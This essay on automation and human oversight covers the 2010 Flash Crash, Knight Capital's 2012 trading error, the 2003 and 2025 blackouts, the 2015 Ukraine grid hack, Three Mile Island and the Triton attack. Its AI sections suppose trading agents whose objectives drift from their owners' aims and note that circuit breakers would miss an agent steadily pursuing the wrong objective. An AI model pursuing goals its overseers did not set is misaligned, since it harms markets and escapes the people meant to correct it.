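On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, released their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* on 18 May and a final report at the end of September.

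The final report traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt, and buyers were already scarce.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | HFT firms and other traders buy many of the contracts |
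| 2:41–2:44 | HFT firms start selling what they have bought. The E-mini falls by about 3%, and traders who profit from gaps between futures and shares carry the fall into the stock market |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | HFT firms trade over 27,000 contracts, almost half of the volume, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
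| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| About 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, roughly 9% below the previous day's close |
| By 3:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again |

The fund company had told its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. HFT firms were now passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them, so the program sold faster as the market got worse. The rule sounds cautious because volume usually rises when there are plenty of buyers.

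The program finished selling in about twenty minutes. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, using manual trading and algorithms that also took account of price and time. The program executed its instructions faithfully, but people had made a mistake in the goals and limits they gave it.

A second collapse followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after an extreme price move so that staff could check the data and decide what to do. Pausing was sensible for each firm because it prevented losses on new trades, but it was dangerous for the market as a whole, which runs out of buyers when many firms stop at once.

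The remaining orders hit "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent or $100,000 that dealers posted only because they were required to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at a cent. Exchange officials cancelled these trades afterwards, so people still had important power over the outcome, though they had been too slow to intervene as it happened.

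Under the NYSE's Hybrid system, a sharp move in a share's price switched off automatic matching and left the specialist, or by 2010 the designated market maker, to run an auction by hand. On 6 May this slowed trading on the NYSE, but orders could go to other exchanges, whose machines kept matching them. Switching to manual trading on one exchange does little good if traders can send their orders to another. NYSE quotes in 1,665 securities also lagged by between 5 and 20 seconds or more for over five minutes from 2:44, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010).

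The futures exchange disputed the official account, objecting that the fund company's orders were a small part of total volume and that the company was a legitimate seller. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to push prices down by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. Officials concluded that HFT hadn't caused the crash but may have made it worse.

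### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had a much simpler accident on 1 August 2012. The NYSE was launching a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code for SMARS, the system that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the servers, and no colleague checked (Feldman, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

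That server, one of eight, still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function was meant to split a customer's order into smaller ones and keep sending them until the whole order was filled. But years earlier Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, and it had never tested whether the old function would still stop when it should.

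From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in SMARS. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked normally, but the eighth began sending orders continuously.

Staff noticed the trouble but couldn't find the cause, and had no written procedure for such an emergency. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers also still had the old function, so they started doing the same thing. The system averaged about 1,500 trades a second until Knight stopped it after about 45 minutes. By then, according to the SEC's order, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares.

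Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a high-frequency trading firm the following year.

Knight's staff nominally had control the whole time, since they could have cut the system off from the exchanges at any moment. If they had done so at 9:35, the loss would probably have been a small fraction of what it was. But they lacked the information to see that shutting everything down was better than searching for the fault.

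### Limits on the machines

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large fall. These weren't triggered on 6 May 2010 because the Dow didn't fall by the required 10%. In June 2010, exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Later that year, the SEC banned stub quotes.

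Price bands began replacing the individual pauses in April 2013. Exchanges can't execute a trade in a share outside a moving range around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the range is 5% above or below that average during most of the day, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the market-wide breakers, which now trip when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

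The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block those that exceed set financial limits or look like mistakes. The rule was already in force when Knight's servers went wrong. Knight had some controls, but they didn't connect the firm's limits on its total holdings to the system sending the orders. SEC (2013) calls the resulting $12 million settlement its first enforcement action under the rule. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the regulator's expectations now include controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

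Price bands and order checks prevent different failures. A price band would have blocked the one-cent trades of May 2010, but Knight could lose huge sums while most prices stayed within a normal range. An order check at Knight could have stopped the excess orders before they left the firm, but it would have done little about the Flash Crash, in which many firms each stayed within their own limits.

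The safeguards have had a mixed record since then. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and it resumed in an orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, however, the price bands triggered almost 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Dealers struggled to value the funds while some of the shares they held were halted, so the pauses added to the confusion.

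None of these measures returned trading from machines to people, so by the definition used here they are restrictions, not reversals. Most of them work by adding another layer of automation. In the response to the Flash Crash, which some writers cite as evidence that regulation works, regulators limited the damage that trading algorithms could do but did not take away their authority to trade.

No one with power seriously tried to reverse the shift to algorithms. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2013 to tax financial trades, which would have made HFT less profitable, and one to make HFT firms in derivatives markets register. None became law, and none would have put a specialist back in charge of matching orders. An exchange that brought specialists back on its own would have lost business under Regulation NMS. Cheaper trading also gave investors a reason to prefer the new arrangement,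 so the fact that no reversal happened doesn't show that people wanted one but couldn't get it.

### From trading algorithms to AI agents

The programs in these episodes followed rules that people had written. AI agents might instead devise and carry out their own trading strategies. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed this prospect in her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026). She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. In shopping and payments, agents have so far mainly made recommendations and left people to complete the purchase, but technology firms and payment companies are working to automate that step too.

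The Bank's figures also suggest that firms were cautious, at least until recently. In a survey of British financial firms that it published with the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures are two years old and come from before most firms had access to capable agents. They also count uses rather than decisions, so a chatbot that helps with staff questions weighs as much as a system that approves a million payments. Many conventional trading algorithms don't qualify as AI, so a firm could truthfully report that none of its AI was autonomous even if ordinary software placed nearly all of its orders.

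Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". For two decades, HFT firms have traded shares without a person approving each order. Removing that approval would be a bigger change for payments, where customers have usually had to authorise each purchase.

Breeden's main worry about markets is that similarly built agents might react alike to the same event and make a fall worse, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners or the public want. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of new circuit breakers or kill switches to stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

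Such limits are very useful for overseeing AI because they can stop a program even if nobody understands why it is selling. But they respond only to visible trouble, such as a plunging price or an impossible order. They wouldn't stop an agent that steadily pursued the wrong objective at normal prices and in normal quantities.

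## Electric power grids: automatic protection and human dispatchers

A power grid can't pause for fifteen minutes the way a stock exchange can, because its wires store no electricity. Generators have to produce as much power as customers are using at every instant. Batteries help by supplying or drawing power, but the total still has to balance.

When a large power station fails, the other generators at first make up the difference from their own momentum. Conventional generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. As the generators slow, the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, vibration can damage the turbines, so generators disconnect automatically, which makes the shortage worse.

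A single power line can be made safe by disconnecting it, but the grid as a whole has no such safe state, because if enough lines and generators disconnect, the resulting blackout also stops trains, traffic lights and water pumps. Many grid failures have come from this conflict between protecting individual lines and generators and keeping the grid running.

### Four layers of control

Engineers divide the work of running a grid by how quickly someone or something has to act.

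| Layer | Acts within | Arrival | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds, or a second or more for backup | Early 1900s | The settings, and which customers lose power first |
| Generator governors | Seconds | 1880s, in the first power stations | How strongly each generator responds |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Late 1920s, with digital computers from the 1960s | The schedules, and which power stations take part |
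| Dispatchers using SCADA | Minutes to hours | Remote switching from the 1920s, computerised in the 1960s | Almost everything, with software to advise them |

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker if the readings look like a fault, such as a tree touching a line. The breaker usually cuts the current within a tenth of a second. Nobody operating a breaker by hand could react that fast, so relays did not have to replace workers who were already doing the job well, as automatic telephone switches did.

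Some relays cut off whole blocks of homes and businesses when the frequency drops below a set value, to bring demand back down to supply. People choose the blocks in advance, but nobody approves the cut when it happens, so grid companies have given a simple device the authority to black out a neighbourhood. American utilities adopted such schemes widely after a blackout in 1965.

A governor works like cruise control, adding steam or water when a generator slows down. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives a typical setting of 5% in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). At this setting, a generator would use its full capacity to counteract a frequency error of 5%, or 3 hertz. A 500-megawatt unit with spare capacity would add about 10 megawatts if the frequency fell by 0.06 hertz. Governors stop the fall, but they don't bring the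 frequency back to 60 hertz.

Automatic generation control is software that sends power stations a stream of small instructions to raise or lower their output. In many regions, other software calculates every few minutes which stations can meet demand most cheaply and sends them new output targets.

Dispatchers work above these layers, in control rooms. They use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements from across the grid every few seconds and lets them open or close breakers remotely. They reroute power, call up reserves, order blackouts in an emergency and restart the grid after a collapse.

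Machines make almost all the decisions involved in running a power grid. But human dispatchers make some of the most consequential ones, and people also set the limits within which the faster, automatic layers act.

### How the software knows what to correct

Most large grids consist of several areas, each with its own dispatchers. If the frequency is low, every area can see that somebody is generating too little, but not who. The area control error (ACE) solves this problem. Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters, the formula is

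ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B(actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the net flow of power to neighbouring areas, with exports counted as positive. B, the frequency bias, represents how much the area is expected to help the rest of the grid when the frequency deviates from its target. Engineers state B as a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz.

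Suppose that an area has agreed to export 500 megawatts but is exporting only 400. The frequency is 59.95 hertz instead of 60, and B is −200. Then

ACE = (400 − 500) − 10 × (−200) × (59.95 − 60.00) = −100 − 100 = −200 MW

The area must generate 200 megawatts more, half to make up its own shortfall and half as its share of the effort to raise the frequency. If it were exporting 600 megawatts instead, the two terms would cancel out and the ACE would be zero. The shortage would then be in some other area, and this one would already be supplying its share of the help.

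Each area recalculates its error at least every six seconds. Dozens of computers can therefore steady the same grid without a central controller or anyone approving their instructions. People still set the goals by agreeing on the exchanges of power between areas. They also set B, under rules covered in *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American transmission grid.

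### The blackout of 14 August 2003

In August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the lost load as 61,800 megawatts and estimates the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, where the alarm software stalled at 14:14 while processing an alarm. From then on, no new alarms reached the control room. The server running the software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed thirteen minutes later. The computers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it. They didn't check with the dispatchers that the alarms were working again, and the dispatchers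 didn't know the alarms had stopped.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines because they touched trees that it had allowed to grow too tall. None of the lines was overloaded, and the first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. But each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The dispatchers could have found out that their alarm system had failed. SCADA was still collecting accurate measurements, although their screens sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh, and neighbouring companies kept phoning them. At 14:32 one company reported that a line it shared with FirstEnergy had briefly disconnected. The dispatcher had received no alarm for it and dismissed the report, a case of automation bias. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) estimates that more than 90 minutes passed before the dispatchers began to suspect their alarm system.

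The Midwest ISO, which oversaw reliability across the region from a second control room, received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened. Its staff missed the signals, partly because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to.

At 16:05:57 a fourth major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected because its relay responded to a heavy load as if it were a short circuit, not because the line had touched a tree.

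The relay made this mistake because it judged the line by its apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current. A short circuit makes voltage fall and current surge, so the ratio drops. A simplified example shows how an overload can look similar:

| Condition | Voltage | Current | Apparent impedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200,000 V | 1,000 A | 200 ohms |
| Short circuit | 100,000 V | 5,000 A | 20 ohms |
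| Severe overload | 180,000 V | 2,250 A | 80 ohms |

Engineers set a relay's most sensitive zone to cover distant faults as a backup in case the relay nearest the fault fails. If this zone trips the line whenever the measured impedance is below 90 ohms, it will respond to the overload in the table as well as to the short circuit.

After the Sammis–Star line disconnected, many other important lines disconnected in the same way, each shifting its load onto others. Protective equipment then shut down generators to prevent damage from the swings in power. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis–Star disconnected, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

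Before that, the dispatchers had an hour to act. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4% of the demand the cascade eventually cut off. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this, and its dispatchers didn't try to do it by hand. They had the authority, but without the alarms they didn't know they needed to act.

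The relays disconnected equipment before it suffered serious damage, which is one reason most customers had power again within days. Replacing a large transformer can take a year or more, so it would be wrong to conclude that the relays did more harm than good.

### Binding rules and better relay settings

Until 2003, American grid companies followed reliability standards voluntarily. The industry had founded NERC in 1968 in response to the 1965 blackout, which had also begun when a backup relay disconnected a healthy line because the line was carrying a heavy load. The Task Force made 46 recommendations and said the most important was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them.

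Congress agreed to binding reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in 2006 and approved the first 83 standards in 2007. Companies could now face fines of up to $1 million a day for a violation. The standards cover tree trimming and dispatcher training, among many other subjects. A later one requires companies to set the relays on important lines so that they generally tolerate loads of up to 150% of the line's rating.

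That rule restricts the relays, but they still disconnect lines automatically. The Task Force also recommended wider use of automatic protection, including automatic load shedding. As after the Flash Crash, part of the response was to add more automation, even though automatic equipment had spread the blackout.

The Task Force also wanted to make it easier for dispatchers to use the authority they had. A dispatcher who cuts power to part of a city to prevent a worse blackout will have to justify the outage, but can't easily prove that the worse one would have happened. The Task Force therefore recommended protecting dispatchers from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

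Dispatchers at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used this authority in the early hours of 15 February 2021. Extreme cold had driven up demand and disabled power stations. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts the winter peak at 69 gigawatts, while planners had expected 67 in an extreme winter. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and generators would have started to disconnect after nine minutes below that level. The dispatchers ordered power cuts that eventually reached 20 gigawatts, and the frequency recovered.

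The cuts saved the grid, though many homes went without heating for days, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. But the dispatchers, unlike FirstEnergy's, had effective control because they could see the frequency falling and had minutes to respond.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The dispatchers in Spain had far less time. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off power to more than 50 million people. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, calls it Europe's worst blackout in more than two decades and the first caused by excessive voltage.

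Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* follows the sequence in detail:

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Dispatchers calm the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs |
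| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Grid companies control voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, as the rules then required. A plant producing 100 megawatts might absorb 20 units of reactive power, but only 10 when its output fell to 50 megawatts. When these plants cut their output, the voltage rose. The higher voltage caused other plants to disconnect,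 and the voltage rose further.

Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but dispatchers had to connect them by hand. Dispatchers had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier because the swings had temporarily lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and dispatchers had no time to connect the rest.

Automation failed in other ways too. Some plants' relays disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or did so instantly when a short delay would have let the spike pass. The automatic schemes for cutting off customers worked as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation. Cutting demand lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise a voltage that is already too high.

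The companies involved disagree about who was to blame. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, replied that its reactors had worked correctly but could not make up for power stations that failed to control voltage as the rules required. After the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) claimed that the panel had found no breach by the operator that could have caused the blackout.

The American research institute EPRI gave more attention to the control room in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and warned that so many can make it hard for dispatchers to keep track of the grid. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which had an interest in drawing attention away from generators, paid for the review.

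The expert panel is a better guide, though not completely detached. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, experts from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies led its 49 members, who included staff from the Spanish and Portuguese operators. The panel found no single cause and did not assign legal responsibility, but it found that several conventional power stations had absorbed too little reactive power and that manual switching had been too slow. pv magazine reported that the dispatchers also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

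The panel recommended connecting shunt reactors automatically and having generators respond directly to voltage wherever possible. Both changes would give machines more authority. A dispatcher in Ohio with working alarms would have had an hour to act, but in Spain the voltage began its final climb less than 90 seconds before the collapse, when even a perfectly informed dispatcher could have done little.

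People could still have affected the outcome earlier. The day before, planners chose which power stations would run on 28 April, and EPRI found that they scheduled fewer stations able to control voltage than for any other day that year. One of these became unavailable that evening, and nobody replaced it. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power would have prevented the collapse.

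People also had to restart the grid, which in Spain took until about four the next morning. Crews in several regions tried and failed to restart local power stations, so they had to wait for electricity from neighbouring areas. The panel recommended testing every three years whether power stations can start without outside electricity. Restarting a grid is an example of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation, in which people keep the rarest and hardest tasks but get little practice at them.

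### Switching by hand in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews were better prepared to work without their computers. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies, which deliver electricity from the main grid to homes and businesses. It was the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

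The hackers had broken into the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen the passwords that staff used to reach SCADA remotely. That afternoon they took over the dispatchers' workstations and opened breakers at dozens of substations, while some dispatchers watched the cursor move across the screen. They then wiped computers and destroyed the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the dispatchers couldn't close the breakers again remotely. They also flooded a call centre with calls to keep customers from reporting the outage.

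The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. For months afterwards, they ran parts of their networks without full remote control. This counts as a reversal, although an unusual one, because SCADA mostly carries out people's decisions. The hackers only had to take over the dispatchers' controls, not corrupt an autonomous system.

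The crews could do this because the breakers still worked by hand, the substations were within driving distance, and the companies still employed people who knew what to do. A company that had cut its field staff to save money might have taken much longer. Crews can do a dispatcher's switching slowly, so a grid can survive for months without remote control. But better preparation wouldn't enable them to do the work of relays or governors, and a grid can't survive for even a minute without automatic protection and frequency control.

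### AI in the control room

Nearly all the automation described so far follows fixed rules. Grid operators have used some forms of AI for decades, as Kroposki points out, but mainly to inform people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that improve forecasts and give dispatchers real-time recommendations. A tool that recommends one action is at level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation.

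The main argument for giving dispatchers AI tools is that they have too much information to handle. Kroposki, who directs a research centre at an American national laboratory, notes that even ordinary bad weather can set off a great many alarms, and presents generative AI as the latest in a line of tools that began with the slide rule. In 2024, a working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a study of how machine learning could help dispatchers cope with too much data. NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association links to the growing complexity of the grid.

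Regulation also favours keeping people in charge. NERC's binding standards require certified people to staff the control rooms that run the main North American grid. The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and requires it to be designed so that people can oversee and stop it. Neither rule prevents a company from giving software more to do, but a company can't simply remove everyone from its control room.

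Neither of the two big blackouts is much of an argument for letting AI control a grid as well as give advice. In 2003, a system that compared the telephone calls with the screens and alerted FirstEnergy's dispatchers that their alarms had failed might have prevented the disaster without operating any breakers itself. In 2025, advice would have come too late once the voltage began its final climb, but the expert panel's proposed remedy for the reactors doesn't require AI. A simple device can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold.

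Advice could still turn into control without any change in the rules. An AI system might, for example, tell a dispatcher to cut off 1,500 megawatts in Cleveland within two minutes. The dispatcher would have the right to refuse but no time to check the calculation. If the system had been right a hundred times before, refusing would seem reckless, so the dispatcher's approval would be close to a formality.

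AI could also gain control of much of the power on a grid without being used in the control room. Machine-learning software already decides when some large batteries charge and discharge, within limits that grid operators set. Similar programs could manage millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Small devices like these can together affect a whole grid. During the Spanish blackout, rooftop solar systems that dispatchers could neither see nor control switched off automatically as the voltage rose, which made the collapse worse.

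## Chemical and nuclear plants: automatic shutdown

Stopping a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor usually makes it safer, which isn't true of a power grid. Engineers have therefore let machines shut these plants down without human approval, while people still decide when to start them and how hard to run them.

Automatic shutdown had no adoption lag in nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's team fitted an automatic safety rod to the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. On the morning of the main experiment, the rod dropped into the reactor before the chain reaction had become self-sustaining, because the team had set its trigger too low. They raised the setting and tried again.

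### Two separate systems

A hazardous plant has separate systems for running it and shutting it down. The system that runs it, called process control, keeps temperatures, pressures and flows at values people have chosen. If operators want a chemical reactor to stay at 150°C, for example, a controller reads a thermometer and continually adjusts a cooling valve to hold that temperature. The operators can change the target or take over the valve themselves, usually from screens much like the SCADA displays grid dispatchers use.

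The safety system acts only when the plant exceeds its limits. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* lists its usual parts as sensors, a logic solver that compares their readings with preset limits, and devices such as valves that bring the process to a safe state. In the example, the system might cut off the supply of chemicals at 180°C. It can't search for a better temperature or restart the plant. Engineers choose the limit in advance, but nobody approves the shutdown itself, which puts the system at about level 7 on the ten-level scale.

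The control and safety systems normally have separate sensors. If they shared a thermometer and it stuck at 150°C, the controller could let the reactor overheat and the safety system would not detect it.

A nuclear reactor's safety system also has to start emergency cooling, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 200 just after shutdown and about 30 several hours later.

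Because a safety system can only stop the plant, its false alarms mostly cost money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses about $1 million in sales at an electricity price of $40 a megawatt-hour. Starting a plant is riskier, since conditions change quickly and many of the usual readings don't apply. In 2005, an explosion during a start-up at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people.

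### Voting among sensors

A safety system with only one sensor must rely on that sensor's reading, but if it has several, engineers can require them to vote on whether to shut down the plant. Suppose each measuring channel has a 0.01 probability of failing to respond to a real emergency, and the same probability of signaling a shutdown when nothing is wrong. If the channels fail independently, the results are as follows.

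| Arrangement | Misses a real emergency | Shuts down for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two channels, either can shut the plant down | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The three-channel system misses an emergency only if at least two channels fail. Any particular pair fails while the third works with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and there are three possible pairs. Adding the chance that all three fail gives

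3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

A two-out-of-three vote is therefore more than thirty times as reliable as a single channel in both respects. It also lets technicians test one channel while the plant runs.

This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, which may not be true. A technician might miscalibrate all three in the same way, or a pipe they share might get blocked. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a common fault that disables all three. That fault alone has a probability of 0.001, and the total chance of missing an emergency rises to about 0.0012, four times the original figure. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring the total below 0.001. Engineers reduce it further by using different kinds of instrument, such as a pressure gauge alongside a thermometer, and by having different people maintain them.

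### Thirty minutes without help

Regulators also limit how much a nuclear plant may depend on operators acting quickly. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. The plant should then need no human action for roughly half an hour. European regulators have a similar rule for reactors, but they measure the time from when the fault occurs, while ONR measures it from when the operators find out. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

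A reactor can fail in many ways, and operators need time to work out which failure they are facing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic plant may need that long in an emergency.

The rule still allows operators to act. British plants should let them start a safety system at any time, but not cancel one that is acting correctly. The rule covers only the accidents that a plant's designers planned for, not more severe ones, and owners of simpler nuclear facilities can argue that they don't need it.

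### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American nuclear power station, shows why regulators worry about operators cancelling a correct action. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close, and cooling water began to escape.

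A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not that the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators took the light to mean that the valve had shut and disregarded signs of a leak, which continued for more than two hours. Their reliance on the light was an example of automation bias involving a very simple machine.

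Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically and were injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. They had been trained to watch the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and to avoid filling it completely, because a system with no steam cushion is hard to keep at a safe pressure. The level was high, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water. But the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere was pushing water up into the tank, which kept the level high even as the reactor was running out of water.

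Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone. Very little radioactive iodine got out, but the reactor never ran again.

The control room's design and the plant's procedures contributed to this, so it would be unfair to put it down to a few careless operators. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to separate the important ones from the rest. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The emergency procedures for a leak were inadequate.

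There had also been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there interfered with the injection too. They were lucky that the reactor was at only 9% power and that they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer and elsewhere saw the danger, as did an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, but nobody passed on the correct instructions to other plants.

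At Three Mile Island, a supervisor who had recently arrived suspected the relief valve, and the crew stopped the leak by closing a backup valve behind it. No automatic system would have done that. So the accident is good evidence against letting a confused crew cancel emergency cooling, but not against having people in the control room.

The NRC responded by restricting operators, not the automatic safety systems. Within weeks, it told similar plants not to override those systems and set conditions that had to be met before operators could reduce the injection. It later required better training, clearer displays and a reliable indication of whether relief valves were open.

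### When the safety system is the weak point

Protecting a safety system from its operators helps only if the system itself is sound. In June and August 2017, hackers used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places the plant in Saudi Arabia. The American government attributed the malware to a Russian state research institute, and CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* describes charges against a man from the institute who allegedly helped deploy it.

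The affected controllers contained three processors that checked one another. This protects well against a broken part, but an intruder who can reprogram the controller can change all three processors at once. The hackers were deliberately trying to create the kind of common fault described in the earlier calculation.

The hackers exposed the attack by accident. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* reports that an unexpected plant shutdown revealed it, and that the hackers' aim remains unclear. The controllers had detected a mismatch between their processors and switched to the safe state. If the malware had worked better, the plant could have run normally for months without anyone knowing that its last protection was gone.

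After Three Mile Island, it made sense to make the safety system harder for people to overrule. Triton shows why people also need a way to check that system and to shut the plant down without it, such as a switch wired directly to the equipment. The two precautions are compatible, because a person can have an independent way to stop the plant without being able to keep it running when the safety system would shut it down.

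### The ironies of automation

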